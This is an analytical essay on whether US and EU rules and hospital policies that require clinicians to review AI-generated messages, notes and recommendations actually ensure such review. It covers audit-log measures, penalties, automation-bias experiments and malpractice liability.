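Patients seldom receive a written promise that clinicians will check AI outputs, even if the hospital has an internal policy requiring it. The messages from UC San Diego Health come closest, because they state by default that the named physician reviewed and edited the text. If a physician there sent a draft unread, the patient would have a false statement in writing, and the log might help prove that it was false.

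Hospital patients also usually get nothing like the PxDx letter. Dababneh knew that Cigna had refused to pay, how much money was at stake, and, by her account, that PxDx was involved. A patient whose physician signs a visit note without reading it isn't told, and may suffer no harm for months, if ever. If the note leaves out a symptom and another physician later misses a diagnosis, the patient may have grounds for a malpractice suit. But to trace the harm to the first physician's failure to read the note, the patient would have to find out that software wrote it and then get the log.

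## Laws and hospital policies that depend on clinician review

Patients can seldom tell whether a clinician read the AI output behind a message, note or treatment, so when a rule requires review, someone else must be able to check that it happened. That depends on what counts as review, what record would prove it, who looks at the record, and what happens if the rule is broken.

The table applies these questions to the main American and European rules. One is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) exemption of some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The state laws are California's AB 3030, on AI-written messages to patients, and SB 1120, on insurers' coverage decisions, and Texas's SB 1188, on health records. The European rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. The last row covers voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits most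 US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group.

| Rule | What counts as review | What record would prove it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | No act by the clinician; the software has to make review possible | None for individual reviews; labeling and design show whether review is possible | FDA | Device rules apply to the software |
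| AB 3030 | A licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message | None specified | State licensing authorities and medical boards | Licensing enforcement or discipline |
| SB 1120 | A competent professional considers the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Written reasons and a named professional, but no log of the review | State insurance regulators | Administrative penalties; a willful violation by a health plan is a crime |
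| SB 1188 | Review consistent with the Texas Medical Board's records standards | None specified beyond the medical record | State agencies and the attorney general | Civil penalties; possible loss of license after three violations |
| Article 14 | An overseer can understand, interpret and override the system | The system's own logs | National authorities | Fines |
| Joint Commission and Coalition guidance | No binding definition | The hospital's own monitoring | The hospital | No penalty |

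### Software that a clinician could review

A company that sells a medical device in the United States has to meet FDA requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory-test devices, or patterns such as the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
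2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or practice guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) contains FDA's current interpretation. FDA issued it on January 29, 2026, to replace a three-week-old version, and lists it as final. It isn't binding, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute.

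The fourth criterion concerns what the software enables, so software that explains its advice properly still qualifies for the exemption if the clinician never reads the explanation, and she has not broken this rule. FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output include the relevant facts about the patient and identify missing data. Some developers may need to run usability tests, which could show that clinicians are able to find and understand the explanation, but not that they read it when they are busy.

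The FDA's examples of software that can qualify for exemption include warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians in Riyadh and Alabama overrode more than 95% of the drug alerts studied there. Exempting such alerts may still be reasonable, because the reason for a drug warning is usually short and a physician can understand it. But the exemption is not evidence that physicians read the warnings.

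FDA takes time pressure into account when the decision itself is urgent. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician probably wouldn't have time to review the basis for its recommendation. FDA also notes that automation bias increases when someone has to act quickly. For example, FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA will regulate it as a device. A sepsis alert would probably be a device for the same reason.

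The line between urgent and non-urgent decisions is still vague. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January 6 version, notes that FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth without explaining when a decision is time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another firm, calls the updates incremental.

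The bigger gap is that a clinician can lack time to review advice even when the decision isn't urgent. In each of FDA's three detailed examples of software that meets the fourth criterion, the agency expects the clinician to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or assess the studies behind the advice. A choice between chemotherapy drugs can often wait a day, but if the oncologist has only two free minutes on either day, waiting doesn't help her assess the studies.

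In *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, the legal scholar Nicholson Price (2024) objects to FDA's 2022 guidance on the grounds that the exemption relies on a professional with the time, training and inclination to evaluate recommendations, while a real clinician may just pick the first item on the list. The 2026 guidance doesn't resolve this, and it relaxes one of the protections he described. In 2022 FDA wouldn't exempt software that gave a single recommendation, because people tend to defer to it. FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. There is a good argument for this change, since padding a list with poor alternatives wastes the reader's time, but a single plausible answer is also easier to accept without thinking.

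Requiring more explanation may not help much either. Price describes an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato, still in progress when he wrote, in which physicians received explanations of a model's recommendations. Those who got a small amount of accurate information performed worse than the model alone. Those who got a lot of accurate information did better, but those who got a lot of only somewhat accurate information did worse again. Long explanations also take longer to read. FDA sensibly advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overload, but developers still have to guess how much a clinician will read.

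### Two California laws

*AB-3030 Health care services* (California Legislature, 2024) took effect at the start of 2025 and covers hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of an email, throughout a chat, and at the start and end of an audio message. The law does not cover messages about scheduling or billing. A clinical message needs neither the notice nor the instructions if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" it.

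The law defines eight terms, including "clinic" and "physician's office", but it doesn't define "read" or "reviewed". Its use of both words suggests that reading alone isn't enough. The law doesn't require anyone to record the review, and the reviewer doesn't have to be the patient's own clinician.

Suppose a patient complains that an AI-drafted reply missed the signs of a blood clot, and the physician insists she reviewed it. According to the log, she opened the 150-word draft and sent it nine seconds later. At an ordinary pace she could have read about 36 words, so a medical board would have good reason to reject her account. If she had kept the draft open for 50 seconds, she could have read every word without looking at the patient's chart, and the board would have to decide whether that counted as review.

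SB 1120 is much more specific about what a reviewer must consider. According to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, 2024, and it took effect on January 1. It applies when a health plan or insurer uses "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to help decide whether care is medically necessary. Because the law covers other software tools too, an insurer would gain little by denying that its code-matching software is an algorithm.

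The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Under California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision. The professional has to review and consider three things:

- the recommendation of the provider who requested the care
- the patient's medical or other clinical history, "as applicable"
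- the patient's individual clinical circumstances.

A doctor who only compares a procedure code with a diagnosis code would have trouble meeting this standard. The insurer's best argument would be the phrase "as applicable", which might excuse a reviewer from opening the patient's history for a routine test. The reviewer would still have to consider the provider's recommendation and the patient's circumstances.

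SB 1120 also makes reviews easier to trace. A denial must explain the clinical reasons, and the notice to the provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. If one doctor signs 3,000 denials in a day, thousands of providers could receive her name and number. The health plan must file its review procedures with the state and keep its software open to inspection. The state's Department of Managed Health Care must review compliance during its periodic onsite survey of each plan.

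An inspector could use those powers to take a sample of denials and compare each explanation with the patient's record. Identical explanations for very different patients would be a warning sign of skipped review, though the explanations may match because many patients are missing the same required diagnosis. The law sets no minimum time for a review, only maximum times, which are generally five business days for a decision before treatment and 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. These limits protect patients from delay, but an insurer with too few reviewers can meet them by reviewing faster.

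Amendments to a more recent California bill, AB 1979, changed a duty to review into a duty to make review possible. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version required hospitals and clinics to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on decision-support output. By July, according to the board's later *Legislative Analysis* (2026), they only had to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgment.

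A hospital could argue that an override button and a written policy satisfy the July wording, but a nurse could reply that she hasn't kept the ability to judge if she has no time to think. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and the union National Nurses United publicly urged Newsom to sign it. Another California bill, *AB2575*, would require a notice telling clinicians that they may override the software when the standard of care demands it. The notice could help where clinicians feel they have to justify disagreeing with the AI, but it wouldn't help anyone spot an error.

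### Texas and the standard of a good record

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, which took effect on September 1, 2025, lets a practitioner use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if she reviews all records created with AI, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. She must also tell her patients that she uses AI. Unlike in California, reviewing the output doesn't remove the duty to disclose.

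An earlier version of the bill had a clearer purpose. According to a Texas Legislature analysis, it required a review of the records to ensure that the data is "accurate and properly managed". A House amendment, also published by the Legislature, added the reference to the board's standards.

Those standards describe what a medical record should contain but not how to review one. The Texas Medical Board's *Medical Records*, in a version current to March 2025, requires a complete, contemporaneous and legible account of each encounter, including the relevant history, examination findings, diagnosis and plan. It doesn't mention AI. Its closest provision requires any pre-populated fields to contain current and accurate information. The board's *Rule Changes Effective September 3, 2026* (2026) didn't change the records chapter.

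Judging the record has an advantage over judging the act of review, because an investigator needs to know only whether the note is complete and accurate, not what the physician was thinking. But a physician can meet this standard by signing an excellent draft without reading it. Reading every line may not be enough if the draft leaves out that the patient denied numbness and the physician forgets it too. To discover the omission, the investigator would need the recording, another witness or the patient's account.

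The board also requires physicians to identify any correction to the medical record and keep the original text legible. This probably doesn't apply to edits a physician makes to an AI draft before signing, because the draft isn't yet part of the official record. A hospital may therefore be able to delete the draft without breaking the rule, even though it would be an investigator's best evidence of what the physician corrected.

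It is also unclear whether the law covers ordinary AI scribes. It requires review when AI is used "for diagnostic purposes". A scribe that suggests a diagnosis seems to be covered, but one that only writes up the conversation may not be. A cautious clinic would review the output of both, since an update can add a diagnostic feature to the same product.

### The European AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act sets requirements for the people who oversee high-risk systems. As Atiku and colleagues summarize it, these people have to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret its output. They also have to be able to disregard, override or interrupt the system where appropriate.

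A documentation tool is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that checks products under EU device law. Writing clinical text doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. So a plain transcription tool may fall outside Article 14 while software that recommends treatment is subject to it, even if the same company sells both to a hospital and clinicians sign both outputs in the same way.

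Article 26 of the Act also places duties on organizations that use these systems. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if it controls them. National authorities can investigate breaches, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for smaller firms.

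The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the oversight duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage of patients, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

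Article 14 comes closer than the American rules to describing what a reviewer must be able to do. Atiku and colleagues use the term "oversight asymmetry" for a mismatch between a reviewer's responsibility and her practical capacity. They examine five elements: the responsibility, the burden of checking, access to the necessary information, the time available, and the authority to act on a problem. Article 14 directly addresses understanding and authority, but it doesn't set a minimum review time or require the hospital to reduce the reviewer's other work.

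A regulator might treat time as part of the "support" that Article 26 requires. That seems fair, because a clinician who can't open the output before her next patient arrives can't usefully oversee it. But a hospital could answer that it provided training, a stop button and an escalation route, and that how long to spend on each output was a matter of professional judgment. The regulator would then need evidence that a competent clinician couldn't review the output properly in the time available. The system's logs may not provide that evidence, since they mainly record what the software did.

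### Voluntary guidance and hospital policies

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. They recommend that hospitals set up governance for AI, train staff, monitor how tools perform after deployment and report safety problems confidentially. These steps are useful, especially monitoring, because a hospital that looks only at sign-offs may not notice when a tool gets worse. But the guidance is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation if its clinicians approve drafts without reading them.

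A hospital can write a more detailed policy than a legislature can, because it controls the software and the schedule. Its software can enforce part of that policy every time, such as the extra step the Groningen hospital requires before clinicians send an AI-drafted reply. The software can't enforce the rest, which is the part that protects the patient, so the hospital has to rely on the clinician or check the messages afterward.

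UC San Diego Health relies more on disclosure, with a default line stating that the named physician reviewed and edited the message. If she didn't review it, that line alone wouldn't satisfy AB 3030, which also requires instructions for reaching a human. A better default would add the line only after the physician does something specific, such as confirming the medication and the follow-up advice. She could still confirm them without checking, but that would be a more definite false statement.

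A workable policy also needs to say who looks at the results. The physician's manager may not want to find out that review takes longer than the schedule allows. The hospital's patient-safety staff would have less of a conflict of interest, but they would need to be able to get a tool switched off or a clinic's schedule changed. Otherwise they would mostly be sending reminders to people who already know the rule.

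### What an audit log can test

Hospitals could use their EHR logs to look for nominal review, but the obvious measures all have weaknesses.

| Measure | What it can establish | How it can mislead | How a clinician could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time open | Whether there was enough time to read the output | The clinician may have been on the phone, or may have read a preview earlier | Leave the window open |
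| Edits | That someone probably read the changed passage | A good draft may need no edits, and an edited one may still be wrong | Change a comma |
| Time between signatures | Whether the clinician signed a batch together | She may have read each output earlier | Pause between clicks |
| Chart pages opened | Whether she had the facts in front of her | She may remember the visit or know the patient well | Open the pages and close them |

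Time open is most useful for catching impossible reading speeds. The minimum time to read an output once is roughly

t = w / v

where w is the number of words and v is the reading speed in words per second. At four words per second, a 300-word note takes 75 seconds. A clinician who knows the patient may skim it responsibly in less. If the hospital sets its threshold at 25 seconds, a third of the full reading time, it will miss many careless reviews but will rarely accuse someone who read the whole note.

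The share of sign-offs below the threshold is a better measure than the average time, which can hide rushed reviews. A physician who signs 19 notes after five seconds each and leaves the twentieth open for 18 minutes during lunch averages almost a minute per note. A monthly pattern is also fairer evidence than a single fast signature, which might have an innocent explanation, such as a colleague reading the note aloud.

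The measure gets weaker once clinicians know the threshold. A hospital could disable the sign button for 25 seconds, but many clinicians would use the wait to answer a message. Requiring at least one edit would produce pointless edits and penalize clinicians for accepting good drafts. Hospitals would do better to use the measures to choose which cases to examine than to set targets that clinicians can meet without reviewing anything.

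The hospital also needs to know whether clinicians miss more errors when they sign quickly. If it audits drafts against recordings, it can compare how long clinicians spent on the faulty drafts they corrected with how long they spent on those they didn't. If careful ten-second reviews of a short alert catch as many errors as longer ones, the hospital has no reason to demand more time. If even two-minute reviews miss most omissions, it shouldn't treat a two-minute signature as proof of safety. A measure of whether a problem was still there afterward, such as Penda's left-in-red rate, is harder to satisfy by clicking without reading.

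Several people may handle the same output, which makes clinicians' review times hard to compare. A nurse may edit a reply for three minutes before the physician approves it in ten seconds, which looks too short on its own. If the nurse was qualified and had the chart open, the patient may have received a better review than most. An investigator should combine the log entries for the whole message before drawing conclusions, then check whether the rule allowed that division of work. AB 3030 accepts review by any licensed or certified provider, so the nurse's review could be enough, but a hospital policy might require the physician's.

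None of the American rules in the table requires a regulator to examine reading times, edits or signing speed. SB 1120 comes closest, because its inspectors have to assess compliance and can examine the software, which gives them a good reason to ask for logs. Texas investigators could presumably request logs after a complaint. The Joint Commission could in principle look at a sample of them during an accreditation visit, but its AI guidance doesn't make sign-off speed a condition of accreditation.

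### When a claim of review removes another duty

AB 3030 lets a clinic leave the notice and the contact instructions out of an AI-written clinical message if a provider reviews the message. There is a reasonable case for this exemption. If a physician has thoroughly checked the text and stands behind it, the patient may not need to know that AI wrote the first draft. People could also come to ignore a notice that appeared on every message, and a clinic that had to add the notice anyway would have less reason to pay for review.

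When the review is nominal, the clinic saves the physician's time and avoids the notice, which some patients might find off-putting. Without the notice, patients have less reason to question the message or complain about how the clinic produced it. A false claim of review therefore makes the breach harder to discover, unlike most other shortcuts in a clinic.

FDA's exemption creates a different incentive because a software company avoids device regulation by designing a product that clinicians can review, while the hospital has to give them time to review it. The exemption usefully gives the company a reason to provide a clear explanation, but little reason to find out whether clinicians read it. If the company learned that hardly any did, it would have an embarrassing finding on record, and the exemption would not require it to fix the clinics' schedules.

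Under SB 1120, a denial needs a professional's decision to be lawful. Insurers have an incentive to obtain that decision as cheaply as possible, especially for small claims. The requirement to consider the individual patient counters that incentive, but only if inspectors check whether the professional did so and not just whether they signed.

California could reduce the incentive in AB 3030 without dropping the exemption. It could require clinics to record who reviewed each message and keep the original draft for a limited time. Or it could require a notice with different wording on reviewed messages. Keeping drafts would increase storage costs and privacy risks. A notice on reviewed messages wouldn't improve the review, but it would at least let patients ask about it.

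### Penalties and enforcement

The statutes set out what agencies may do about a breach, but it isn't clear that any agency has penalized a clinician or insurer for doing a required review of AI output in name only. The Cigna litigation, still unresolved, is a private lawsuit under other laws. Texas requires an investigation of any credible allegation, but someone must first suspect a problem and report it.

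The size of the penalty matters less than the chance of getting caught. Let c be the cost of a real review, q the probability that an agency detects a nominal one, and F the penalty. On money alone, the nominal review is cheaper whenever

q × F < c

Suppose a Texas physician's time costs $120 an hour and properly reviewing an AI-drafted note takes one minute, or $2. Texas can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation. If each unreviewed note is a separate violation and she expects the full penalty each time she is caught, skipping the review saves money on average only if fewer than one in 2,500 unreviewed notes is detected.

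A court might instead treat a year of unread notes as one continuing violation, because the law caps the penalty for each violation in a single year "regardless of how long the violation continues during that year". A physician who writes 20 notes a day for 220 days would spend about 73 hours on one-minute reviews, at a cost of roughly $8,800. Under that reading, she would save money by skipping the reviews even if she were certain to pay the $5,000 penalty. The limit for a knowing violation is $25,000, so the state would have to catch about 35% of offenders for the expected penalty to equal the cost of review.

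This calculation leaves out other reasons to comply. Most physicians don't want to harm a patient to save two dollars, and a negligence claim could cost far more than the statutory penalty. The licensing agency can also suspend or revoke a license after three violations, which threatens a physician much more than a fine does. It matters less to the person who sets the physician's schedule, unless that person also holds a license or is responsible for the clinic's compliance.

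SB 1120 allows administrative penalties for each failure, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. One inspection of an insurer with thousands of similar denials could reveal many breaches. The inspector would still have to establish that the named professional didn't consider the required facts. A log showing that she never opened the records would help, unless the approval screen had displayed the necessary information. If it had, the inspector would need to know what the screen contained and how long she had it open. The onsite surveys are probably the best opportunity to find out, because inspectors can choose denials that no patient has appealed.

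## Would more time make clinician review reliable?

Inspections and audit logs can push clinicians to review AI outputs, and managers can give them time to do it. But the patient is protected only if a clinician who checks an output also notices what is wrong with it. The share of errors that review catches is roughly

share caught = a × d

where a is the share of outputs that clinicians actually check, and d is the share of errors they notice when they do. Suppose clinicians check 40% of outputs and notice a third of the errors in them. They catch 13% of all errors. Enough time to check everything would raise that to 33%. Doubling d with no extra time would raise it to 27%, and doing both would raise it to 67%.

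Physicians in the simulation of patient messages caught about a third of the errors, though some may have been skimming. If careful review usually catches that few, protected time is worth having but leaves most errors in place.

### Experts who follow a wrong suggestion

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes in detail the best-known experiment on this, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

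Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. The correct suggestions probably helped, so the gap overstates how much the wrong ones reduced accuracy. No patient was at risk, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those from systems used in clinics, although AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely errs.

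Experience clearly helped. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group got more than twice as many right as the least experienced, but still got more than half wrong. A training course can't replace years of reading mammograms. The experiment provides less evidence about protected time, because the researchers varied the suggestions and not the time available.

Software can also mislead by leaving something out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people search less well where the software has flagged nothing. Clinicians may therefore also struggle to catch omissions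 in AI-drafted notes.

Clinicians catch errors more often in some outputs than in others. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. That is a worrying amount of needless treatment, but clinicians still rejected about three-quarters of the errors, and they could check each reading against the tracing. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. So d probably varies a lot between outputs, and a hospital shouldn't assume that success with one carries over to another.

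### Trained physicians and flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional references or both. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

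Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

The physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, many times what a clinician with a full patient list can spend on a draft note, so it is hard to blame the whole loss on a lack of time. They may still have felt rushed, though. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the set-up as close to real clinical work, where increasing cognitive demands may affect decisions.

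The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But a hospital that relies on a similar course as its main safeguard should expect errors to get through.

Telling clinicians which outputs to doubt may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, describes a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, again with deliberate errors in three of six recommendations. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light color that the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than the group that saw only the recommendations.

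This is encouraging, but errors planted by researchers may be easier for other models to spot than a model's own mistakes. If all the models share a misconception, the physician sees a wrong answer marked as correct.

The order of work matters too. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment. A radiologist can fairly easily read the image first, but a clinician who writes a reply before opening the AI's draft defeats the purpose of the draft.

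### A ten-second countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

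In 38 of the 560 readings with AI (7%), an expert who had been right without AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Exactly half of these mistakes happened under the countdown, but those were larger, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also gave the AI's figure slightly more weight when they were rushed.

The AI also corrected 29 wrong answers. With its help, the experts' average error across all readings fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

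With only 19 cases in each condition, each true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 10%, so the rates could differ quite a bit. Some experts would also have changed their answers on a second look without any AI, and a countdown differs from the pressure of a waiting room full of patients. Within these limits, the result suggests that protected time would make some mistakes smaller but not much rarer.

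Estimating cells is a visual judgment, and looking at the image for longer may not improve it much. Extra time should help more when checking means opening the chart, phoning a pharmacist or asking the patient again.

### What a physician can be sued for

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the physician fell short of the standard of care and that this caused harm. Courts usually base the standard on what physicians customarily do. Sánchez points out that using AI isn't yet customary, so a physician isn't negligent merely for not using it. A physician who does use it can be liable in several ways.

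A physician may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she accepts a wrong output, and if she overrides a correct one, the patient can argue that she disregarded information she had. In Toro-Tobon's thyroid nodule example, an endocrinologist who overrides the AI's warning has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable for the delay if the nodule turns out to be cancer. Accepting the warning would at worst lead to an unnecessary biopsy, which is less likely to end in a large claim. A physician who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to agree with an alarming output even when she thinks it is wrong.

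A physician who signs an AI draft without reading it is in a particularly weak position. In *The BMJ*, Daniel Sokol advises doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation with reasons beyond the fact that the system produced it, and to record those reasons. A physician who hasn't read the draft has no such reasons, and the log may prove that she never opened it.

The patient would still have to show that the physician would have prevented the harm by reading the draft. The physician's lawyer could cite the experiments to argue that many careful physicians miss the same kind of error. That argument might help the physician in court, but it would be awkward for a hospital that had told regulators and patients that physician review kept the tool safe.

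According to Sánchez, Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Physicians can't yet tell from these allegations how a court will divide the blame.

The business professor Christopher Myers and two co-authors argue in *JAMA Health Forum* that the current arrangement puts an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians. As Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* summarizes their case, physicians have to avoid both trusting wrong advice and ignoring right advice, often without any way of knowing which is which. Myers and his co-authors cite research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable for bad outcomes involving AI than hospitals, vendors or regulators. Jurors may well share these views, although they aren't legal rulings.

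They want health care organizations to provide checklists, track where the AI works well or badly, and let physicians practice in simulations. Tracking seems the most valuable, because a physician can't do it alone. A checklist could help too, but it would take time that clinicians already lack.

### Equipping the reviewer or relieving her

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen want to keep human oversight and make it work. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they say the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Hospitals should plan for these from when they buy a system until they retire it.

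There is a good case for this view. Most clinics that rely on sign-off have never met all four conditions, so their poor results don't prove that review can't work. At Penda Health, clinicians resolved many more red alerts once the software was faster and they had coaching. A clinician can also examine the patient, ask another question or notice that someone looks ill, which a distant regulator can't do.

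But many of the radiologists and pathologists in the experiments followed wrong AI advice even though they knew their field, had the image in front of them and were free to disagree. They didn't know when the AI was likely to be wrong, and a hospital can tell them only if it measures the AI's errors. Meeting the four conditions would cost a hospital much more than adding 15 minutes to the schedule.

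Toro-Tobon and his co-authors object that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They also note that the tools differ widely. Hospitals often develop their own risk scores, and much of the generative AI in primary care is general-purpose software that no one regulates as a medical device. A physician's review may be almost the only check on an unregulated product.

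In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) divides oversight among national bodies, hospitals and the clinician in the room, and argues that the clinician now carries too much of it. The Regulatory Review recounts one of his examples, a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A physician at another hospital would have seen only an occasional odd result, but a test on a few hundred local X-rays could have revealed the problem before anyone used the model.

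For now, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited review duties. In the longer term, he wants developers to test systems for use with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are on the market. He acknowledges that local testing takes staff and expertise that small hospitals often don't have. A national testing service could partly make up for that shortage, but it couldn't check whether an individual draft left out something the patient said.

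### Harms that no single case reveals

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in *The Lancet* that human oversight of medical AI works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection, as Pakenham-Walsh (2026) reports in *Who's really in the loop?*. They cite lack of time, but they also argue that a single reviewer can't see some harms at all, especially those that fall on people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

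Sánchez describes a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care by using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. When researchers simulated using a direct measure of illness instead, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A physician reviewing one patient's score would have had no reason to suspect that the algorithm was selecting too few Black patients.

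More time per case wouldn't help much. If a model misses a disease in 10% of the patients who have it in one group and 20% in another, it takes about 200 such patients from each group to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. An analyst with the hospital's records could make the comparison in an afternoon, but a physician who saw one such patient from each group every week would need almost four years, and would have to find out each time whether the model had been wrong.

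Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and making the organizations that design and deploy the tools liable. Institutional liability seems the most practical of the three, because it puts the cost of poor monitoring on the organizations that can pay for better monitoring. Their argument is less convincing as a reason to give up case-by-case review, because even if a statistical audit may show that a scribe records the wrong knee in one of every thousand knee cases, somebody still has to correct the note before the operation.

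### Saving review for the riskiest outputs

If clinicians can't check everything, they could check the most dangerous outputs properly and spend little time on the rest. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes sorting tasks into four tiers.

| Tier | Example | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dose | Makes the decision and formally confirms it, with a second review if the stakes are high |
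| 1 | Draft note, summary of past results | Checks for errors and omissions before signing |
| 2 | Suggested diagnoses, drug interaction warnings | Reasons independently, then accepts, changes or rejects the output |
| 3 | Follow-up scheduling, low-risk referrals | Steps in when a case falls outside the institution's rules |

A task moves to stricter review if a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, if the decision is urgent, if the model is uncertain or the clinician disagrees with it, or if biased advice could affect the patient's care. Only high-risk decisions require a pause. The institution monitors overrides, ways of bypassing the checks and the burden on clinicians.

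Checking only the high-risk outputs individually could give a physician much more time for each. A physician with an hour for 60 outputs has one minute for each. If 12 are high-risk and the rest need no individual check, she has five minutes for each of the 12.

The danger is that a task can be sorted into a category with too little review. Pan and colleagues put drafting a note in the second-lightest category of human control because they consider it low-risk and easy to verify. But omissions in draft notes are hard to verify, and many clinicians don't have time to follow the rule that they should check for them. The framework draws on existing research, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces harm. As with selective checking of the adherence reports, a hospital should audit a category before it relaxes review there.

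### Evidence for taking the check away

In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that human checking may soon make some AI care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that pairing people with AI improved results when people alone were better than the AI, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made its results worse.

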